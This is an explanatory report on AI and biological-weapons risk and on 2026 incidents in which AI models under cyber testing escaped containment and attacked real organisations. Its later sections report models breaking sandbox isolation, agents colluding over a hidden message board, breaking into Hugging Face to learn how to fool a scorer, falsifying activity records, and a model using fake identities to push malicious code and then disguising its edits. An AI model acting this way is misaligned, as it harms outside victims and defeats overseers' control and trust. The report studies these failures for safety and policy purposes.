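None of the cases above is known to have involved an open-weight model. The closest case is another test by journalists, in which NBC News tried in October 2025 to get dangerous instructions from four OpenAI models, including two open-weight ones, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Nasni Consultants' *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (2025) reports that the tested models "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests".

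The chikungunya case may also have involved an open-weight model. Anthropic does not name the more permissive models that received the questions Claude would refuse, so they could have been open-weight or closed.

As with cyberattacks, the lack of recorded cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that those models are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI found the misuse by monitoring their own services, and Indian police reportedly recovered the doctor's ChatGPT history only after arresting him with illegal weapons.

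No recorded criminal case involves specialised biological models either, which learn from proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. They do appear in research on the risks. Ynetnews describes another demonstration, a study in the journal *Science* in which AI tools generated thousands of variant genetic sequences for dangerous agents. Some of the systems that companies use to screen DNA orders failed to detect these variants, and the researchers proposed ways to fix the problem.

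Anthropic's venom case comes closest to someone whose purpose is in doubt actually using a specialised tool. The researcher used Claude to build software that generates and improves toxin molecules. Anthropic could ban the account, but software running on the researcher's own computers would keep working. The case counts as closed-model use when cases are sorted by model, although a separate program does the biological design.

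### What the absence of an attack can support

ChatGPT has been available for about four years, and none of the cases described here is a completed biological attack with AI's help. That is reassuring, but it limits the risk less than one might think. If such attacks happened at random at a steady average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in four years would be:

P(no attacks in 4 years) = e^(−4*r*)

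This probability falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.75. Four years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against an average rate higher than three attacks every four years, but they are compatible with any lower rate, including zero. Four more years without an attack would only halve the limit, to about three every eight years. Both limits are far too high to be very reassuring about an event that could kill very large numbers of people.

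The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions, that the rate stays constant and that somebody would recognise an attack. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models. Most of the four years therefore involved weaker models than the ones people use now. Anthropic also notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. Even if investigators recognised an attack, they might never learn whether the attacker had used AI.

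The recorded cases are better evidence of demand. They show that people ask closed models for help with poisons and biological weapons, and that some have received detailed answers. They also show that scientists at institutions Anthropic distrusts go to considerable trouble to use Claude.

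## How much does AI help with biological weapons, and do open weights change that?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably help beginners complete the main steps in making a virus. They helped much more with written and computer-based work, and models have improved since. The best open-weight models of 2026 outscore expert biologists on written tests, and anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. The added danger depends largely on whether an attacker would struggle more with the knowledge or with the lab work.

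### The laboratory trial of 2025

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people eight weeks to teach themselves laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have internet access with AI tools blocked.

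Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. The tasks modelled creating a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

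Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
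| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full sample. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than the full-sample comparison because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

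### What the trial cannot rule out

With only nine successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, this range corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed at the core tasks, or more than twice as likely.

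Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The researchers combined the data from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. This suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

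The result still surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They therefore expected risk to rise less than laboratory skill, perhaps because an attacker needs much more than skill.

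Participants in the trial had a working laboratory and the right materials somewhere in the stockroom, and they practised separate, partly simplified tasks without combining them. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the full process, but could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes the result more relevant to open-weight models than a trial of ordinary commercial services would be.

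### Did the models give bad advice?

Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Those who had AI lost confidence in it as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI heavily were no better at growing cells than people who used it little. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

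One explanation is that text can't teach manual skill. Another is that the models were often wrong, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence for this. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. They analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks together with researchers from RAND, an American research organisation.

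The DNA task began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

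This matters for later models, because their advice can improve even if users' lab skills don't. Suppose all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would then have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is a high estimate, since the people who chose badly may also have been worse at the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but no large laboratory trial has tested it yet.

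### Trials at a computer, and trials with experts

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews both this study and the laboratory trial, and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

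*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had a small sample for so many tasks. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, and 47 people with programming experience typically did one computer task each. But the effect is large, and the models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

Results for one of those models, Claude Opus 4, also differ between written work and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial in which Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 2.53. It also lists two very small laboratory studies from 2025. One, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, favoured AI but was too small to be conclusive.

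Experts may matter more than novices because they start much closer to being able to cause harm, but they are harder to study. The best evidence on experts using a 2026 model comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Their plans scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI, significantly higher than the 0.37 with the internet alone, but reviewers did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Like the novices' computer tasks, the exercise measured what people could write down.

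There appears to be no published trial of experts using AI in a laboratory. A researcher who worked on the novice trial explains why in a commentary for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). Teams of experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the study itself must avoid producing dangerous knowledge. The researcher argues that work on piloting study designs should start now.

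### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to handle living cells without contaminating them. People who doubt that chatbots can produce bioterrorists often argue that a novice with perfect instructions would still fail in the lab without tacit knowledge.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can describe those things in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three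 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight.

Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons. Their conversations with models are good evidence that the models contain a great deal of knowledge, but, like other tests by experts, they don't show what a novice could do with the answers. The laboratory trial gave novices mostly newer models and found no measurable gain on the core tasks. If those models could guide beginners as well as Brent and McKelvey believed the 2024 models could, the trial would probably have found a clearer difference.

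Even so, the trial supports part of their case. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without any teaching. In the DNA task, many people in the AI group had already made mistakes in planning, so their failures are little evidence of how well they could do the lab work.

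Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
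| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think expert judgement is a real barrier but basic laboratory skill is a weak one. They point out that teenagers learn the basics and that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. They also say the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The trial fits their view of manual work better than it fits this claim. Fewer than one in five people in either group completed the DNA task or produced the virus, although both tasks were simpler than what an attacker would face.

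Success in the trial was also concentrated in a few capable beginners. About nine members of the internet group produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells successfully. Five people completed all three core tasks, so more than half of those nine had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. An attacker who succeeded would probably come from that capable minority, and a trial that measures AI's average effect provides little evidence of how much it helps them.

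If Jia and colleagues are right, the order in which people acquire these skills is a reason for concern about better models. A beginner can learn the manual part by repetition, but judgement takes years to develop, and advice from a good enough model might replace it. The models of 2025 were apparently not good enough, at least for people who couldn't tell when the advice was wrong.

Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or exceeded experts. The researchers also had one of OpenAI's smaller 2025 models write and run the instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Someone would still need access to such a robot.

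### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested only how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by modifying it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

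They started with the larger model and trained it to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's general ability stayed about the same. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. They gave a separate version extra training in hacking.

They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with rival open-weight models:

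- **OpenAI's own biology tests:** The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
- **SecureBio's biology tests:** On average over four tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.
- **Hacking:** It scored below o3 on hacking puzzles. Neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

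OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. Since the altered gpt-oss was overall no better than o3, and only slightly better than existing open-weight models, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

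The test was more demanding than those open-weight models usually got, and one of its flaws strengthens the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because, according to METR's commentary, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent, another closed product, as High in biology in July 2025, so gpt-oss was not far below the threshold. The scores also don't account for monitoring, which OpenAI can do for o3 but not for a private copy of gpt-oss.

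The laboratory trial later gave OpenAI's judgement some indirect support. Participants could use o3 and several stronger models, but showed no measurable gain on the core tasks. An open-weight model at o3's level probably wouldn't have helped them much more, though the trial's wide margin of error applies to this inference too.

### How far open-weight models have moved since

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the broadest recent comparison. In November 2026 this American company tested its first open-weight model, Beam, alongside twelve others, including gpt-oss-120b. It used newer versions of SecureBio's tests:

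| Subject of the test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

The expert figures are low because the questions are hard and most of the tests give no credit for partly correct answers. In several tests, the experts answered only questions that suited their own field, so the comparison isn't exact.

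All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the test about human pathogens. Even gpt-oss-120b, without any malicious training, therefore scored well above the expert reference. Open-weight models had passed the experts on this test by the summer of 2025 and have improved only moderately since, with the best model of November 2026 at most 13 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Reflection AI acknowledges that such scores don't show whether a model would improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

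Reflection AI also gave the models ten DNA-design problems that required several steps and software. Eleven of the 13 models, including Beam, solved each problem at least once in three attempts. No one made any DNA, so this test also measures skill at a computer.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam would not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, but it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and other models of mid-2025, while Reflection AI compared Beam with the much newer GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Every release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

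Laboratory trials can't easily keep up with new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's commentary suggests running a trial about every six months, with developers tightening safeguards later if the results are worrying. It adds that this works only if a release is meaningfully reversible. An open-weight release is not, so any laboratory evidence about its effect would have to be gathered before the release.

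### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of filtering for language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

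O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats, and the models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it. This is the strongest evidence that a safeguard can survive in an open-weight model. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find some of what its developer left out. The models were also far smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026, which might work out more of the missing material from the rest of biology.

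OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological text and also used about half as much of several general biology datasets. To test the effect of that cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject when half the available texts are removed, though not when all of them are.

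Filtering looks weaker in **specialised biological models**. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues studied models including Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. In some cases, a little retraining quickly restored the missing ability. Even before retraining, the model contained some useful information about viruses, presumably because it could generalise from other organisms. AISI's finding on filtered protein models supports the same conclusion.

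The missing data may also be easier to replace for such a model than for a language model. Much of it is in public scientific databases, already in the right format, whereas the dangerous knowledge in a language model's training data is scattered across many kinds of text.

It is unclear how widely developers will use filtering. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual material from Beam's training data but put off filtering for particular kinds of harm until future models.

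### Biological design tools and the agents that operate them

Specialised models of this kind are among the biological tools that scientists use to predict how a protein will behave, design a new one or analyse a genome. These tools help to develop vaccines and medicines, but some could also help to design a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled tools released since 2019. Most are open, because academics generally publish their software. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

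So far, the main protection has been that these tools are hard to use. The user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the data correctly and make sense of the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could take over much of this work, which could let untrained people use existing tools and help experts design threats that would otherwise be beyond them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published the paper and helped to fund the 2025 laboratory trial.

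The Forum's brief draws mostly on conversations with experts and describes what agents "may" do. Lee and colleagues at RAND tested what agents could already do. They asked seven leading models to choose the right tool for a task. Many scored about 80% on simple questions, but all did worse when they had to apply the same knowledge to a realistic research scenario. The agents could also operate two protein tools, but most made mistakes on some attempts, often in handling data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

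At that level of reliability, an agent would be most useful to someone who could spot its mistakes, so for now experts are a more immediate danger than novices. A design on a computer is also only a prediction, and someone would still have to make and test it.

Open weights make a clear difference here. The leading closed models often refused Lee and colleagues' requests, or a filter blocked them, particularly when the task involved viruses. An attacker could avoid both the refusals and the filters by using an open-weight agent. If the biological tool is also open, the whole design process can run on private computers.

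The Forum doubts that safeguards built into the tools would be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends adding other controls, including limits on access to the agents and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Of these two, only the screening would still apply to someone who had downloaded both the agent and the tool.

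## What happened when AI models under test attacked real organisations?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models under test had attacked real organisations or people. The models were doing hacking exercises with their cyber safeguards off, and they attacked targets outside the exercises. The known damage was smaller than in the worst deliberate attacks, but some victims never noticed, and one case went undiscovered for about seven months.

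### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on flawed software. In July, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents. Starting on 8 July, some of them broke out of the isolated test environment and reached the public internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI stated in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. The agents took access keys, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. They also used four accounts on other services, whose login details were already exposed online.

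Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. According to The Decoder, it also contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's report says that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems started the investigation that linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion.

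OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI found they had taken it over. The company made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

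OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

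OpenAI said in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they did so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The models could already produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI. They spent only six days on the premises, and their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents during training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They acknowledge that it could have made mistakes or given too charitable an account.

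### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The security company Irregular built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

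- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in about an hour, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database.
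- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic began notifying the victims on 27 July. It had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the attack.

Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. It also reveals that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, so the harm was worse than the July report suggested.

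After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude did the detailed review of the 9.2 million records flagged by the first scan, and an earlier automated search had missed one case.

The six runs in the July report were out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total includes runs in which Claude could have gone online but had no reason to, so the rate isn't a good estimate of how often Claude would attack a real target if it had the chance.

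### AISI's test with internet access

The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's incident began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely to take such actions, but the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

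In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Further cases and a suspicion of publicity

OpenAI disclosed other cases that summer. On 20 July, it said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026). The AI Incident Database also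 lists an August report that a Meta model had exploited a flaw in a real outside service during a cyber test. The problem therefore probably extended beyond one company's models or one badly built exercise.

A publicity stunt is a poor explanation for the main cases, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one, meant to show how powerful the models were. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and AISI is a government body that does not sell models. Developers may still benefit if the incidents make their models look powerful.

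### Three ways onto the internet

| Test | Models | How they reached the internet | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Defeated the isolation | Break-in at Hugging Face; private code and data copied | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Connection left open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations; some records deleted | Anthropic, in July |
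| Anthropic, January | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Connection left open by mistake | Break-ins at outside systems | Anthropic, in August |
| AISI, July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Access granted on purpose | None found | AISI |

The three causes call for different fixes. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open internet connection by checking for it before the tests began. AISI had deliberately given models open internet access, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer does this by default in its cyber tests. OpenAI had the hardest problem, because its agents got onto the internet even though it had tried to keep them offline.

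The causes also affect how much the behaviour reveals about the models. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, which was a clear sign that they were going where they shouldn't. In Anthropic's tests, Claude did not break through a barrier, and its instructions said it had no internet access. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, and nobody had told them what they must not do on it.

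### What the models did when the targets looked real

Leading models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could compare what a model wrote about its target with what it did next.

**Opus 4.7** recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

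Early in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It soon concluded that everything was simulated and continued. Anthropic showed the evidence from that run, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

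**Anthropic's research model** also concluded at first that it was in a simulation, but it stopped when it found that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. In July, Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic later replayed the situation, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

**OpenAI's agents** had instructions to use only one particular flaw in the target software. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because it might help the group cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined quickly.

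At first, AISI could not tell when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. It later repeated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

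### Was it a failure of operations or of alignment?

An aligned model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by staying within the limits they set. In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that there was no internet access and asked it to attack a target, without saying which systems were off limits. These exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing target was not necessarily real. Claude also had no goal beyond finding the flag.

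The other two tests provide evidence for this reading as well. Some of AISI's instructions were faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. In ExploitGym, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

(0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 47

So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents given tasks that may have been impossible kept looking for other ways to score, and a better test would have given them less reason to do that.

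In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement because it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. In one experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. Stronger signs of a real target raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. If an honest mistake about the setting had caused the attack, the stronger signs should have made the model go ahead less often.

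When told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three steps in between. Clear instructions would have helped, but their effect might have faded during a run of many hours.

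OpenAI found evidence of misalignment in its training records. Its models had sometimes been rewarded for getting a right answer by forbidden means, which made them more likely to try such means again. This cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their activity records. The agents were making small experiments in deceiving the automated scorer and did not appear to be hiding from people.

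The two readings are compatible, and one can test them by changing the setting and the model separately. Changing only the setting makes a large difference. In an early OpenAI experiment, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99% when it ran with the instructions and tools of OpenAI's coding product. Changing the model also matters. In Anthropic's re-creation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

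Effective isolation would have prevented all of these attacks however the models behaved, which makes it the more dependable protection. But operational failures explain the OpenAI case least well, because isolation was in place and the models got past it. AISI (2026) similarly holds that alignment failures contributed to its own case, and that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model misbehaves.

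It is less clear whether newer models have really improved. Anthropic suspects that changes in training helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results may not carry over to real targets. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. That was true in these experiments, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing while it was attacking real companies.

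### Do these incidents count as misuse?

These incidents were containment failures, not misuse, because the testers wanted the models to attack only fictional targets or systems set up for the tests.

Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion much like one by a criminal. In a database that records only the type of model, the case would correctly be classified as a closed-model attack, but this would group an accident with espionage and extortion. Banning accounts or screening customers would not have prevented it.

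Lack of intent also doesn't settle who was at fault. OpenAI resumed its tests soon after agents had taken over one of its internal services, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how the agents were communicating. That excuse would be much weaker now. A developer that knowingly repeated such a test without better isolation would be accepting a risk to outsiders who had not agreed to it, even though it did not intend an attack.

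### Are closed developers a source of risk in themselves?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that governments concentrate on testing models before release, although companies use their most advanced models internally long before then. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a check tied to the release date would never have applied to it. Toner also notes that no existing policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the public or the government.

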